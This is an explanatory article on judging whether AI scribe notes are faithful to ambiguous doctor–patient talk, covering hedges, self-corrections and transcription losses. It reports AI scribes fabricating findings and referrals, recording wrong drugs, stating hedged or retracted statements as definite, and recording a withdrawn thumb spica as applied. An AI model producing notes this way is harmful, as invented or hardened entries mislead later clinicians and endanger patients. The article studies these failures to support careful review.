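# Judging whether a summary of an ambiguous clinical conversation is faithful

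## How a consultation becomes a note, and what "faithful" means

An AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. In polls by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, the share of general practitioners using one rose from 22% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 (Ursin and Salloch, 2026, *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*). Other clinicians, insurers and sometimes the patient use the signed note, and most of them never heard the conversation. The note is faithful if the conversation supports it. This is easy to judge for much of a consultation, but harder where the talk is ambiguous, as ordinary conversation often is.

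In an invented example, a doctor asks a patient whether she still takes her ramipril every day. Ramipril is a blood-pressure drug that gives some people a dry cough. "Um, most days, I think," she answers. "I stopped for two, no, three weeks in March. That cough was driving me mad." One scribe might write: "Takes ramipril regularly. Stopped for three weeks in March because of drug-induced cough." Another might write: "Thinks she takes ramipril most days. Stopped for three weeks in March. Had a troublesome cough."

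The version with "drug-induced cough" is easier to act on, but it changes "most days, I think" to the more definite "regularly" and adds a diagnosis that nobody has made. She presumably mentioned the cough to explain why she stopped, and the more literal version keeps her words but loses that explanation.

Her "I think" is a hedge, a phrase that weakens or limits what a speaker commits to. "Two, no, three" is a self-correction, in which she replaces one figure with another. The link between the cough and the tablets is an implicature, something she means but leaves the doctor to infer.

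Conversation analysis, the turn-by-turn study of recorded talk, can settle some of these questions without guessing what a speaker had in mind. Analysts use each speaker's response to the previous turn as evidence of what that turn meant to the people in the room. Suppose the doctor replies, "Yes, ramipril can do that, let's try something else," and the patient says, "Oh, good." The doctor has treated the patient's earlier remark as a complaint about the tablets, and the patient had a chance to object but didn't. This exchange makes the case for writing "stopped because of cough" considerably stronger.

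### From sound to signed note

A scribe works in steps, and each step has only the output of the one before it. In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, Kuhn (2026) traces these steps from microphone to transcript to draft and points out that anything lost or distorted in one step may carry through to the draft.

Audio alone misses much of what happens in a consultation. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), 14 of the 17 Toronto-area family doctors studied described scribes leaving out things that doctor and patient had understood without words. For example, patients point and say "it hurts here". One doctor discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a woman who had metastatic cancer. The cancer did not appear in the note, though both of them knew about it. Some doctors respond by narrating aloud,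 and a general practitioner in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues) described speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room".

Speech recognition removes most "um"s. Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, ran a current recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, on meeting recordings that contained 3,067 instances of "uh" and "um", and it transcribed 201 of them (6.6%) correctly. The model does pick up the sound. At 77% of the filler positions that Kim sampled from other meetings, the filler was among the model's five most likely next tokens, but the model usually output the word after the filler instead. The recogniser also turns cut-off words into whole ones and collapses repetitions, and Kim's method for recovering lost fillers could not restore either. Silent pauses are generally lost too, because an ordinary transcript records words but not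 timings.

This results from a choice that developers have mostly left implicit. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, distinguish a verbatim transcript, which keeps fillers, restarts and corrections, from an "intended" one, which keeps only the fluent message. In an intended transcript, the ramipril patient says "I stopped for three weeks in March", with no sign that she first said two. Her "I think" is more likely to be kept, since it consists of ordinary words. OpenAI trained Whisper, its widely used speech recogniser, on a mixture of both styles with nothing to tell them apart, so it may keep a hesitation in one place and drop it in another. Whisper has no setting for choosing a style. Users can prompt it to keep the fillers, but *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) warns that such prompts often lead it to add words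 that nobody spoke.

Even software built to transcribe speech verbatim handles "um" better than restarts. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), one such program, CrisperWhisper, got 93% of filled pauses right but only 30–56% of word-level disfluencies (broken-off and repeated words). Restarts matter more than filled pauses in a clinical note, because a speaker who restarts may be changing a fact.

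How much transcription errors matter is debatable. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of conversational fillers benign, and it often is. *WER is Unaware* (2025) describes a patient who was asked about nausea and answered, "Uh, no, no, been feeling fine actually". The software dropped the "Uh" and transcribed "feeling" as "sitting", but a clinician judged that the meaning had not changed.

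Some evidence points the other way. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026), in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, trained classifiers to identify the function of an utterance (asking, answering, acknowledging, holding the floor) and then cleaned the transcripts as speech software often does. Full cleaning, which strips punctuation as well as fillers, lowered the score in all 75 comparisons with neural models. Removing fillers alone had mixed effects on telephone calls. None of the conversations were clinical, but the results suggest that the small noises in speech help a reader, or a language model, interpret the words around them.

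The risk is clearest when a patient answers with only a short sound. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), the recogniser's most common substitution was transcribing a hesitating "uh" as an acknowledging "uh-huh". If that happens after "Any chest pain?", the transcript records a yes that the patient never gave. The review *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation* describes a 2023 test in which Google's and Amazon's recognisers got 94.7% and 98.7% of the clinically relevant sounds of this kind wrong. Those products are now old, and the test covered only 36 re-enacted consultations.

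Short words are just as vulnerable to transcription errors. Jiang and colleagues played 272 simulated consultations to the same system, with and without added noise. In one, the patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", but the noisy transcript omitted "don't". Mild background hum raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of notes that a language model judge rated unsafe rose from 13.6% to 27.2%. A buyer who asks a vendor only for its word error rate would miss this increase.

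The software must also decide who spoke. Kuhn notes that a mistake here can turn a doctor's question into a patient's report, or a father's illness into the patient's own, even when every word is transcribed correctly. Identifying the speaker correctly does not always prevent such errors. One of the Toronto doctors saw a man who mentioned that his wife's leg also hurt, and his note included her leg pain.

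A language model then drafts the note from the transcript. It selects and rearranges the content, as Ursin and Salloch put it, rather than simply shortening it. Kuhn lists overstated certainty and overconfident completion of familiar clinical patterns among the typical faults of this step. Ramipril followed by a cough is one such pattern. Developers try to restrain the model with instructions, such as the prompt printed in *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026) to use only what the dialogue explicitly states and to preserve its uncertainty, but the model cannot preserve uncertainty that is missing from the transcript.

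Finally, the clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Fluent prose makes errors harder to spot, and omissions are hard to spot because nothing on the page marks them. One doctor in Huang and colleagues' study found an unfamiliar statement in a draft and could not tell whether the patient had said it or the scribe had made it up, putting the odds at "50/50". The transcript may not help, because if it reads "three weeks", only the audio or the doctor's memory can show that the patient hesitated over the number.

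### Whose word each part of the note rests on

Many clinical notes follow the SOAP layout, which has four parts (subjective, objective, assessment and plan). The parts differ in subject matter and in whose statements can justify an entry.

| Part | What it holds | Whose word it rests on | Example from the ramipril visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Symptoms, history and concerns as the patient reports them | The patient's | "Thinks she takes ramipril most days" |
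| Objective | Examination findings, measurements, test results | The examiner's or the instrument's | "Blood pressure 150/92" |
| Assessment | Impression, working diagnosis, alternatives | The clinician's | "Cough probably due to ramipril" |
| Plan | Treatment, tests, referrals, follow-up | The clinician's, with the patient's agreement where she has to act | "Stop ramipril, try an alternative" |

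So the same words can be faithful in one part of the note and unfaithful in another. "Cough due to ramipril" reports the patient's theory under Subjective, but under Assessment it is a diagnosis, which is faithful only if the doctor made it. Doctors examine patients largely in silence, so a scribe has no basis for recording a finding under Objective unless the doctor says it aloud or types it in. This includes pertinent negatives, the findings that matter because they are absent. Doctors in the Toronto study found it awkward to tell a patient all the things they were not seeing.

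### Faithful, factual, entailed

Researchers who study automatic summaries call a summary faithful if its source supports it and factual if it is right about the world. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators mark the unsupported parts of one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. One article, about the London mayoral race, never mentioned the year of the election. The journalist's own summary gave the year as 2016, which was correct but, by this definition, unfaithful.

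Maynez and colleagues sorted the unsupported material into two kinds. Intrinsic errors misuse what is in the source, as when a system called Sadiq Khan, a candidate in the article, a former mayor. Extrinsic errors add something that isn't in the source, such as the year. Roughly, intrinsic errors contradict the source and extrinsic errors add to it, although an intrinsic error need not be a flat contradiction (the article gave no grounds for calling Khan a former mayor). A note that put the ramipril break at two weeks would contradict the patient, while one that listed asthma would add to what she said.

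In Maynez and colleagues' 2020 study, additions were the more common kind of unfaithful content, and more than 90% of them were false. The systems tested are long obsolete, so that figure should not be applied to today's scribes, but the question of which additions to accept still matters. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept an addition if background knowledge showed it to be true. That is reasonable for the date of an election but a bad rule for a clinical note, because background knowledge can confirm that ramipril causes coughs but not that it caused this patient's cough.

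Conversely, a sentence can belong in the note even though the recording does not support it. One Toronto doctor told a patient that she had a lump that needed further investigation, and afterwards wrote privately that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. Those details are legitimate because the doctor examined her and is responsible for the finding. If the software had produced the same words from the same recording, they would have been fabricated, even though they were true.

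The strictest test of support is entailment. A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is. "I stopped my ramipril for three weeks in March" entails "She interrupted her ramipril in March". Even combined with her remark about the cough, it does not entail "She stopped because of the cough", though few listeners would understand her differently. A checker that required entailment would reject that sentence. Maynez and colleagues used a looser test, accepting anything a reader could infer from the source. Researchers disagree about how much inference to allow in medicine, and *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that flagging every claim not explicitly stated confuses valid clinical inference with fabrication.

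These definitions were developed for news articles and are harder to apply to conversations. *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2021) lists multiple speakers, drifting topics and frequent back-references among the things that make dialogue harder to summarise. Speakers also correct themselves, and a verbatim transcript keeps what they first said, whereas a published article contains only the author's final version. The ramipril patient did say "two" before correcting herself, so writing "two weeks" in the note would match her words but misreport what she meant.

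### The Ontario tests

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) provides the clearest public evidence of such errors in products on the market. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every bidding vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The auditor then reviewed their comments on the 20 vendors that won approval. All 20 produced at least one inaccuracy. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and the evaluators also found an invented "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

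A wrong drug contradicts the source, and "no masses found" adds to it. That invented negative is particularly dangerous because a later reader may think somebody checked for masses. The missing mental-health details neither contradict the source nor add to it. A note can leave out the reason for the visit even if every sentence in it is faithful, so faithfulness alone doesn't make a note good.

The tests are dated, and two recordings per vendor are too few to yield an error rate for ordinary practice. The vendors also generated their notes offline, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), objected that the findings describe 2024-generation scribes and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the note. The C.D. Howe Institute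 (2026), a Canadian think tank, calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and humans check the drafts.

Falk is right about the age of the software. Ontario's record on the other two conditions was poor. Accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of the 530 points, about 4%, with no minimum, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval. Guidelines called for doctors to review the drafts, but no one required them to confirm in the software that they had done so.

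## Reading hedges: how much the speaker committed to

A clinician reviewing a scribe's draft has to decide which hedges to keep, such as "I think", "maybe" and "sort of". A note that includes every hedge is tiresome to read, but removing them all would present guesses as facts. No blanket rule works, because people hedge for different reasons and only some of those reasons matter to the next reader. Four invented exchanges show the difference.

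Sometimes the speaker is unsure of a fact. On a Friday, a doctor asks a man with suspected shingles when his rash came up. "I think it was Tuesday," he says. "Or was it Monday?" The day matters because antiviral tablets for shingles work best if the patient starts them within about three days of the rash. A faithful summary would be "Rash appeared Tuesday, possibly Monday." Summarizing his answer as "Rash appeared Tuesday" would be hardening, which means writing a possibility, a plan or a hedged report as definite or done.

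A speaker who gives an approximate amount can seem unsure of the fact. Suppose a clinician asks a woman how much weight she has lost, and she says, "Oh, a couple of pounds." She knows she has lost weight and has rounded the amount because an exact figure isn't needed. A summary that says she "has lost a couple of pounds" is faithful. "May have lost weight" is unfaithful because it casts doubt on the loss itself, and "lost 2.0 lb" is unfaithful because it is more precise than her answer.

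Patients also hedge out of deference to the doctor's expertise. A woman with pain under her ribs says, "I wondered if it might be my gallbladder." When the doctor asks why, she says her mother had the same pain before having her gallbladder removed. She may be fairly sure of her theory but is leaving the judgment to the doctor. A faithful note would read "Wonders whether the pain is from her gallbladder; mother had same pain before gallbladder removal." A note reading "Gallbladder pain" would present her suggestion as a finding.

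A hedge can also be a polite way to refuse. A doctor offers a man physiotherapy for his back. He says, "I'm not sure that's really for me," and the doctor answers, "Fine, we'll leave it." Both understand that he has said no, so "Declined physiotherapy" is a faithful summary even though it drops the hedge. "Unsure about physiotherapy" is closer to his wording but misreports his answer, and a colleague who reads it may well offer him physiotherapy again.

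### Patients explaining their own illness

Conversation analysts have studied deference closely because patients often arrive with a theory. In *Doing attributions in medical interaction*, Gill (1998) studied recordings of 15 patients and four doctors at an American outpatient clinic. The patients offered explanations cautiously, played down what they knew and often presented a theory as a speculative question. Gill concluded that patients and doctors both treat the patient as an authority on what she has experienced but not on why it happened.

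This distinction helps when checking a note. If a patient says "I think it's worse at night," the doubt is probably real, because she knows her symptoms better than anyone else in the room. "I think it's my gallbladder" is harder to interpret, because she might say it whether she was guessing or nearly certain. Gill's study describes how patients hedge their explanations in a small sample, but it doesn't measure how often they firmly believe the explanations they hedge.

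A patient can sound much less sure of a diagnosis than he is. *How Patients Handle Lay Diagnoses during Medical Consultations* (Pomerantz, 2002) describes a man who had struggled with his breathing for months. He began, "I think I might have al-", then broke off and said he didn't know if he was developing allergies or had a cold. When the doctor asked about pets, he said he had had a dog for about nine years and a cat for about two, and added, "I'm blaming the cat of course". Later he joked about getting a doctor's note to say that the cat had to go.

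Pomerantz reads the early hedges as tactful because they left the diagnosis to the doctor and gave the man a reason for coming. He may also have hedged to be fair to his wife, who had urged him to make the appointment and apparently had a different theory. When he spoke plainly, the doctor cautioned him to try to be as open-minded as possible, then asked whether his symptoms were worse near the cat.

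A note based only on the patient's opening words would say he was unsure whether he had an allergy or a cold. "Suspects an allergy to the household cat" is better because it reflects what he said later. The note could state "cat allergy" as a diagnosis only if the doctor had said so.

Patients may also play down the diagnosis they fear most. *Communication in Primary Healthcare* (Barnes and Woods, 2024), a review of 177 conversation-analytic studies, describes American patients who raised serious conditions such as heart trouble while presenting them as unlikely. A patient who says "It's probably not my heart" can therefore be asking the doctor to check it. A summary that says "Patient does not think the pain is cardiac" would be close to the patient's words but leave out the worry.

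Even a hedged diagnosis can affect what the doctor thinks the visit is for. In *Presenting the problem in pediatric encounters*, Stivers (2002) compared parents who described only symptoms with parents who also suggested a diagnosis, across 360 American visits with 14 doctors. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's summary, *Pediatricians may feel pressured to prescribe antibiotics when parents imply a diagnosis*, parents gave only symptoms in 52% of cases, named a possible diagnosis in 16% and implied one in another 10%, for example by mentioning a "barky" cough, which suggests croup.

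Doctors took a symptoms-only account as a request to evaluate the child, and a suggested diagnosis as a request to confirm and treat it. Of the diagnoses parents suggested, 82% were ones doctors typically treat with antibiotics. One of the agency's examples, "I think she probably has an ear infection because she's been having pain", contains two hedges, but a doctor could still feel pressured to prescribe.

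"Mother thinks an ear infection is likely because of the pain" would faithfully record that sentence. "Ear pain" omits her theory, which may explain much of what the doctor said next. "Mother requests antibiotics" goes too far, because a parent who suggests a diagnosis may not want a drug for it. In British consultations analysed in *Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication on antibiotic prescribing for children*, a fifth of parents suggested a viral illness, which antibiotics do not treat.

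### Doctors stating a diagnosis

Part of the difficulty in reading doctors' hedges is telling doubt from a reference to evidence. Peräkylä (1998), in *Authority and accountability*, analysed more than 100 videotaped consultations in Finnish primary care and found three ways of delivering a diagnosis. Some doctors stated it flatly ("It is X"). Some alluded to evidence without describing it, typically with a phrase like "It seems to be X". Others described the observations that supported it.

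In Peräkylä's account, "seems" shows that the doctor is relying on some evidence, such as what she has just seen or felt. She may also be in doubt, but the word alone doesn't establish that, even though most lists of hedges would include it. In a summary, "appears to be sinusitis" allows both readings, whereas "sinusitis, diagnosis uncertain" allows only the reading that she is in doubt.

A flat statement also doesn't prove that the evidence was stronger. Barnes and Woods report that the Finnish doctors usually made flat statements right after the physical examination, when the patient had just watched them gather the evidence. They explained more of their reasoning when the examination was less recent, when they were uncertain, or when the diagnosis might conflict with the patient's own ideas.

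When a doctor looks into a child's ear and says only "It's an ear infection", a scribe can record that under Assessment but has no basis for writing "eardrum red and bulging" under Objective.

Flat diagnoses were the majority in the Finnish recordings from the 1990s, but hedged ones outnumbered them in American visits from 2003 to 2005. Sometimes the doctor names no diagnosis. In *The diagnostic moment*, Heritage and McArthur (2019) examined 201 conditions that American doctors treated and found that only 53% came with a spoken diagnosis to which the patient could respond. For the rest, a scribe that must fill in an Assessment may have no diagnostic statement to copy.

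In everyday conversation, people seldom mean "I don't know" literally. They use it to hesitate, soften a disagreement or close a topic. *Saying "I Don't Know"* (Menichetti, Gerwing and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of ordinary talk in which only 7.6% of 210 instances expressed a real lack of knowledge. It then uses video of 20 Italian fertility consultations with ten doctors to examine what doctors mean by the phrase.

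The doctors said "non lo so" or a close variant 82 times, and 73 of these (89%) were literal. In 49 of the literal uses the doctor lacked the information, in 17 the doctor was unsure about something just said or done, and in seven the doctor sought information from the patients. Of the other nine uses, six concerned the relationship, as when a doctor avoided taking a position, and in three the doctor was only managing the conversation, for instance to get time to think. All 29 uses that concerned medical matters, such as treatment or causes, were literal.

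A doctor's "I don't know" often belongs in the note. One couple in the study wanted another round of donor treatment. The doctor put them on a waiting list but said "we don't know", and could not say for sure that the clinic would be able to treat them within three months. "On waiting list; clinic cannot confirm treatment within three months" is a faithful summary, but "Treatment expected within three months" is not, because the doctor was careful not to promise that.

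Another doctor, discussing whether a couple should wait or go abroad for treatment, said "I do not know what to suggest to you". Menichetti and colleagues class this as managing the relationship, because the doctor was declining to steer the choice. It would be fair to summarize this as "No recommendation given on treatment abroad", but not as "Doctor lacks knowledge of treatment abroad".

The 89% figure can't be assumed to hold elsewhere, because fertility doctors face unusually many questions that nobody can answer, and one researcher did most of the classifying, with a second checking a fifth of the cases. But the gap between 89% and 7.6% is very wide, and a reader or language model that interprets a doctor's "I don't know" the way friends use it will often misread the doctor.

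### Why a list of hedge words is not enough

Searching the transcript for words such as "maybe", "might" and "I think", then checking that each has a counterpart in the note, will catch some cases where a tentative statement became firm in the note. It will also raise false alarms. A doctor who says "I think we'll stop the ramipril today" and then prescribes a replacement has made a decision, so it would be wrong to write "Consider stopping ramipril" in the note.

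The search for hedge words will also miss doubts expressed without them. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a review, gives the example of a doctor who begins, "the most common reason for the lining to be irritated is…". The doctor is describing patients in general and has not said that this patient has the common cause, so a note that lists it as the diagnosis overstates the doctor's commitment. The review's other examples include "I hope you don't have…" and even the direction of the doctor's gaze, which no transcript records.

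A slower method works better. It has four steps:

1. Write out the claim without the hedge. "I think I fainted on Tuesday" becomes "I fainted on Tuesday".
2. Note who is hedging, and whether the matter is one that this person is placed to know. A patient can speak with authority about her own fainting, but much less so about its cause.
3. Work out how much of the claim the hedge covers. The speaker may be sure of the faint and unsure of the day, or sure of the day and unsure whether she really lost consciousness. Stress and timing often settle this, so the checker may need the audio.
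4. Look at how the next speaker treats the claim, and then at whether the first speaker accepts that treatment.

Another of Pomerantz's cases shows why the last step has two parts. A man had experienced pains around his chest, stomach and back, and his father and uncle had both had bypass surgery. By the time of the visit, he thought the cause was probably digestive and wanted the doctor to confirm it. He asked whether he should "be concerned more about heart", and the doctor said "Sure".

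According to Pomerantz, the doctor at first misunderstood the man and thought he was asking whether his worry was reasonable. When he went on, "Or is it something else", she replied that they would work through it. A scribe that paired his question with her first answer would record her as agreeing that the heart is the main concern, a medical opinion she hadn't given.

Later he brought up the family history again, and this time she gave an opinion. She said she didn't want to jump the gun, but what he described sounded more likely to be gastrointestinal than cardiac. She added that doctors always think about both because the cardiac cause is more dangerous.

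Without the hedges, the doctor's claim is that the pain comes from the gut. The matter is within her expertise, so the statement can go under Assessment. "More likely" compares two causes, and her remark about jumping the gun marks the whole opinion as provisional. The man only murmured in response, so we can infer little from his reply. A faithful summary is "Provisionally, gastrointestinal cause more likely than cardiac; cardiac cause not ruled out." Writing "Non-cardiac chest pain" would be unfaithful and could discourage the next doctor from looking at his heart.

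The fourth step often gives no quick answer. Gill found that doctors don't have to interrupt their questions to assess a patient's theory, and Barnes and Woods note that some theories never get a response. A doctor's silence therefore doesn't show agreement or rejection. In other cases the response comes much later. Barnes and Woods describe a Dutch patient who thought he or she might have something like a cold but had also tried a rub for muscular pain. The doctor ruled out a respiratory infection only after the examination, and later still said that a muscular cause was plausible after all. A checker who stopped at the next turn would have missed both responses. If the method leaves the matter open, it is safest to keep the speaker's own wording.

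### Do patients just hedge out of habit?

One objection is that people often say "I think" out of habit, so a note loses nothing by leaving it out. Some evidence supports this. The man with the cat hedged at first but turned out to have a firm opinion, and "I don't know" in everyday talk is mostly not about knowledge. If the note's purpose were to record what patients privately believe, dropping a hedge would sometimes make it more accurate.

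However, the same man hedged when he first put his theory to the doctor and stopped once they were talking about the cat. Pomerantz also thinks that the man began with a barely audible "I got" and abandoned it for "I think I might have", which would mean he replaced a plain statement with a hedged one. This evidence comes from a single patient and a doubtful half-second of tape, but it is hard to explain as pure habit.

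Listeners also respond to hedges. Barnes and Woods report that in British, Finnish and American recordings, patients said more in reply when the doctor sounded uncertain about the diagnosis. These studies observed ordinary consultations and did not vary the wording experimentally, so the difficulty of the case may explain some of the effect. They also examined doctors' hedges, not patients'. Still, the pattern would be unlikely to recur in three countries if hedges carried no information.

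The objection also confuses belief with commitment. A note records what the patient was prepared to tell the doctor, and someone who says "I wondered if it might be my gallbladder" has not asserted that it is, even if she is privately certain. If she turns out to have an ulcer, she will not have misinformed the doctor, but a note reading "Patient reports gallbladder disease" would make it look as if she had.

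Some hedges can be left out of a note. If a patient says "I felt a bit, sort of, dizzy", the note can usually say "felt dizzy", since the patient's care is unlikely to depend on the rest. Keeping every such phrase would also make the few that matter harder to notice. It is safer to keep a hedge about a date, a dose, a cause or a diagnosis, because an unnecessary "thinks" only takes a moment to read, while a missing one can lead a later doctor to rely on something that nobody in the room was sure of.

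## Following self-corrections: which version stands

Unlike a hedge, which only weakens a claim, a self-correction withdraws it and usually replaces it. The ramipril patient's "two, no, three weeks" is easy to follow. Corrections are harder when they run over several turns, involve both speakers or break off halfway, because a checker then has to work out which statements the speaker still stands by.

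### How people repair what they say

Conversation analysts call this repair. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks set out the classic account in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), using recordings of everyday talk. In "two, no, three", "two" is the trouble source (the word or phrase that needs fixing), "no" signals that a repair is starting, and "three" is the repair. Often the signal is a word cut short, a stretched sound or an "uh", which speech recognisers tend to discard.

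Speakers fix most problems in their own speech, usually before anyone else has spoken. In one recording, a speaker begins to ask "what are you so ha-", says "er", and finishes with "unhappy", reversing the meaning of the cut-off word. A recogniser that completes cut-off words could print "happy unhappy", with nothing to show the next model which word the speaker meant. Another speaker says that a store has terra cotta floors, pauses, and adds "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo." The first sentence is complete and fluent, so software that reads one sentence at a time would have no basis for rejecting it.

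A listener can also start a repair. One speaker said that somebody had stopped them "from selling cigarettes". After a second's silence the listener asked, "From selling cigarettes?" and the speaker answered, "From buying cigarettes." Schegloff and colleagues found that listeners mostly point out the problem this way and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they know the right word.

A doctor who repeats a patient's words as a question may be asking the patient to confirm or correct them. A doctor who asks "Fifty milligrams?" is not stating the dose, and the patient's next answer determines which figure stands. If the patient says "Yes, fifty", the original figure stands.

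Sometimes a misunderstanding becomes clear only when the listener replies. A woman called Annie asked which ones were closed and which were open, and the other speaker pointed and said, "Most of 'em." Annie then explained, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." The reply was about shelters, so it doesn't answer her question about roads.

The same thing could happen in a consultation. A doctor asks a man whether he is still taking his tablets, and he says, "Every morning." "Sorry, I meant the antibiotics," the doctor says. "Oh, no, I finished those." A note reading "Takes antibiotics every morning" would pair the doctor's corrected question with the man's answer to the original one.

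Nearly all the repairs in the 1977 account began within three turns, counting the turn that contained the problem, so reading two turns past a doubtful statement will catch most of them. But people also leave many mistakes uncorrected, so a doctor's failure to query a figure is weak evidence that the figure was right.

### The last version usually stands

The default rule is to record a speaker's last version of their own claim and leave out the version it replaced. The speaker has withdrawn the earlier version, so including it attributes to them something they no longer assert. If a patient says they stopped ramipril for two weeks and then corrects this to three, the note can say "stopped ramipril for three weeks" without adding "initially said two".

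The last version may be less definite than the first. One speaker recorded in the 1977 study mentioned reading a story today, then said "not today, maybe yesterday, aw who knows when". If a patient dated a fall like that, "Fell recently, unsure which day" would be a faithful summary, but "Fell yesterday" would state a guess as fact.

A figure that a speaker corrects can still be true of something else. Another speaker claimed to be home by ten past one on certain days and, when the listener queried it, said, "Two o'clock. My class ends one ten." A patient who says she took her insulin at eight, then "No, nine, I ate at eight", has told the doctor that she ate at eight and injected at nine. Both times belong in the note if the gap between eating and injecting matters.

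Occasionally a self-correction is clinical information. A patient who keeps revising the year of her operation may have trouble with her memory, and in a memory assessment those revisions are part of the doctor's observations. If a man first says he drinks "a couple of glasses" and then admits to a bottle most nights, the summary should record the bottle. His first answer is still worth mentioning briefly, so that the next doctor knows to ask more than once.

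### The thumb spica

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a case where the default rule would have given the right answer. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint or cast that keeps the thumb and wrist still, then immediately said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm", and substituted a wrist brace. The correction was very clear, with an apology, an explicit "not" and a replacement. Scribe A nevertheless recorded "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B also recorded the withdrawn device as care the patient had received. In some cases the entry contradicted the plan in the same note.

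The scribes wrote that a spica was applied, but the clinician had only proposed one and then retracted the proposal. Fox and colleagues describe this error as treating a retracted utterance as the final decision. They could not place it in any category drawn from the published schemes, since the clinician did mention a spica and the scribes hadn't reported a denied symptom as present. The word "applied" would have been hardening even without the retraction, because it turns a proposal into a completed action. A colleague who read the note could reasonably look for a thumb injury that nobody had diagnosed.

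The audit lists 11 findings of this kind, seven from Scribe A and four from Scribe B. All 11 come from one consultation, and because several searches flagged the same mistake, they amount to about two distinct errors. They show that this kind of failure occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

Scribe B worked from replayed audio, but Scribe A received the written transcript, so a speech recogniser dropping the word "not" can't explain Scribe A's error.

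### When the last version is not enough

**A correction may cover only part of a claim.** *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No 40", which changes the amount but not the recipient. Likewise, a patient who says "I take two of the white ones in the morning, no, at night" has changed only the time, so the note should read "Takes two white tablets at night".

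A correction can also be less certain than the statement it corrects. A patient who says "It was my left ear, actually, maybe the right" withdraws the left without firmly asserting the right. The note should say that she is unsure of the side and now thinks it may have been the right. The earlier version matters here because a doctor would want to examine both ears.

**A patient may deny a symptom early and report it later.** Suppose a man says no when the doctor asks about chest pain. Ten minutes later, while describing his flat, he mentions tightness across his chest when he carries shopping upstairs. He doesn't indicate that he is correcting his earlier answer, and he may not think of tightness as pain, so both statements could be true.

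A faithful note would read "Chest tightness carrying shopping upstairs; answered no when asked about chest pain." "Denies chest pain" on its own would be dangerous, and "Chest pain on exertion" would attribute to the patient a word he had rejected. The denial is worth keeping because another doctor who asks the same question may get the same answer. If the doctor had asked again and the patient had said, "Oh, I suppose that is pain," the later answer would replace the earlier one.

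Some scribes' notes contain false denials. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, a patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both.

**Two speakers may never agree on a version.** The default rule applies only when one person revises their own claim, so it doesn't favor whichever speaker went last. In one of Schegloff and colleagues' recordings, Ben hears pigeons and Bill says, "Quail, I think." Ben considers this, then insists that it is a pigeon. Listeners often soften their corrections of others this way, so Bill's "I think" may be politeness rather than doubt.

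If a woman says she had her hip replaced in 2019, her husband says 2021, and the doctor moves on without resolving it, the note should give both years and who supplied each. If the date doesn't affect her care, "hip replaced, year disputed" is enough. If they disagree about whether penicillin once made her ill, the note should include both versions, because both are clinically relevant until somebody checks.

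**A restart does not always replace what came before.** The annotation rules in *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) class "Hey, I can take a look at—" as abandoned because no further content follows. "Take that left— actually, maybe right turn" is a self-correction because the meaning changes, and "to— to activate that door" is only hesitation.

A patient might say, "I had some bleeding after— anyway, it's my knee I came about." She has changed the subject but hasn't taken back what she said about the bleeding, so a faithful summary still includes it. The scribe can write "Mentions some bleeding, circumstances not given" but shouldn't guess how the sentence would have ended.

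Some abandoned sentences contain no claim. "Sometimes at night I think about— no, it's nothing" doesn't support an entry saying that the patient has suicidal thoughts or one saying that the patient denies them. The doctor should ask, but if they didn't, the note should quote the patient's unfinished words exactly, because they are clinical information.

People also make slips that nobody corrects. *SPACER* (2025), a dataset of word errors in telephone calls, gives the example of a speaker who says people don't want "the heat of the northeast". Most listeners would understand that the speaker meant "cold". But when a patient says "left knee" and seems to mean the right, a scribe should keep the patient's word and flag it rather than silently correcting it, because the clinician can check which knee hurts.

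### What cleaning a transcript removes

Human editors routinely make such changes. *FT Speech* (2020), which describes a collection of Danish parliamentary recordings, explains that if a member said "against" when the party was in favour, the official report would read "for". The editors would also remove restarts, and a reader of the report couldn't tell that they had changed anything.

Software that produces an "intended" transcript likewise keeps only the final version of a self-correction. When this works, it applies the default rule correctly and makes the next model's task easier. *Mind the Pause* (2026) argues for cleaning transcripts on these grounds. It treats repeated fragments and abandoned clauses as artifacts to remove, and reports that disfluencies worsen both question answering and translation.

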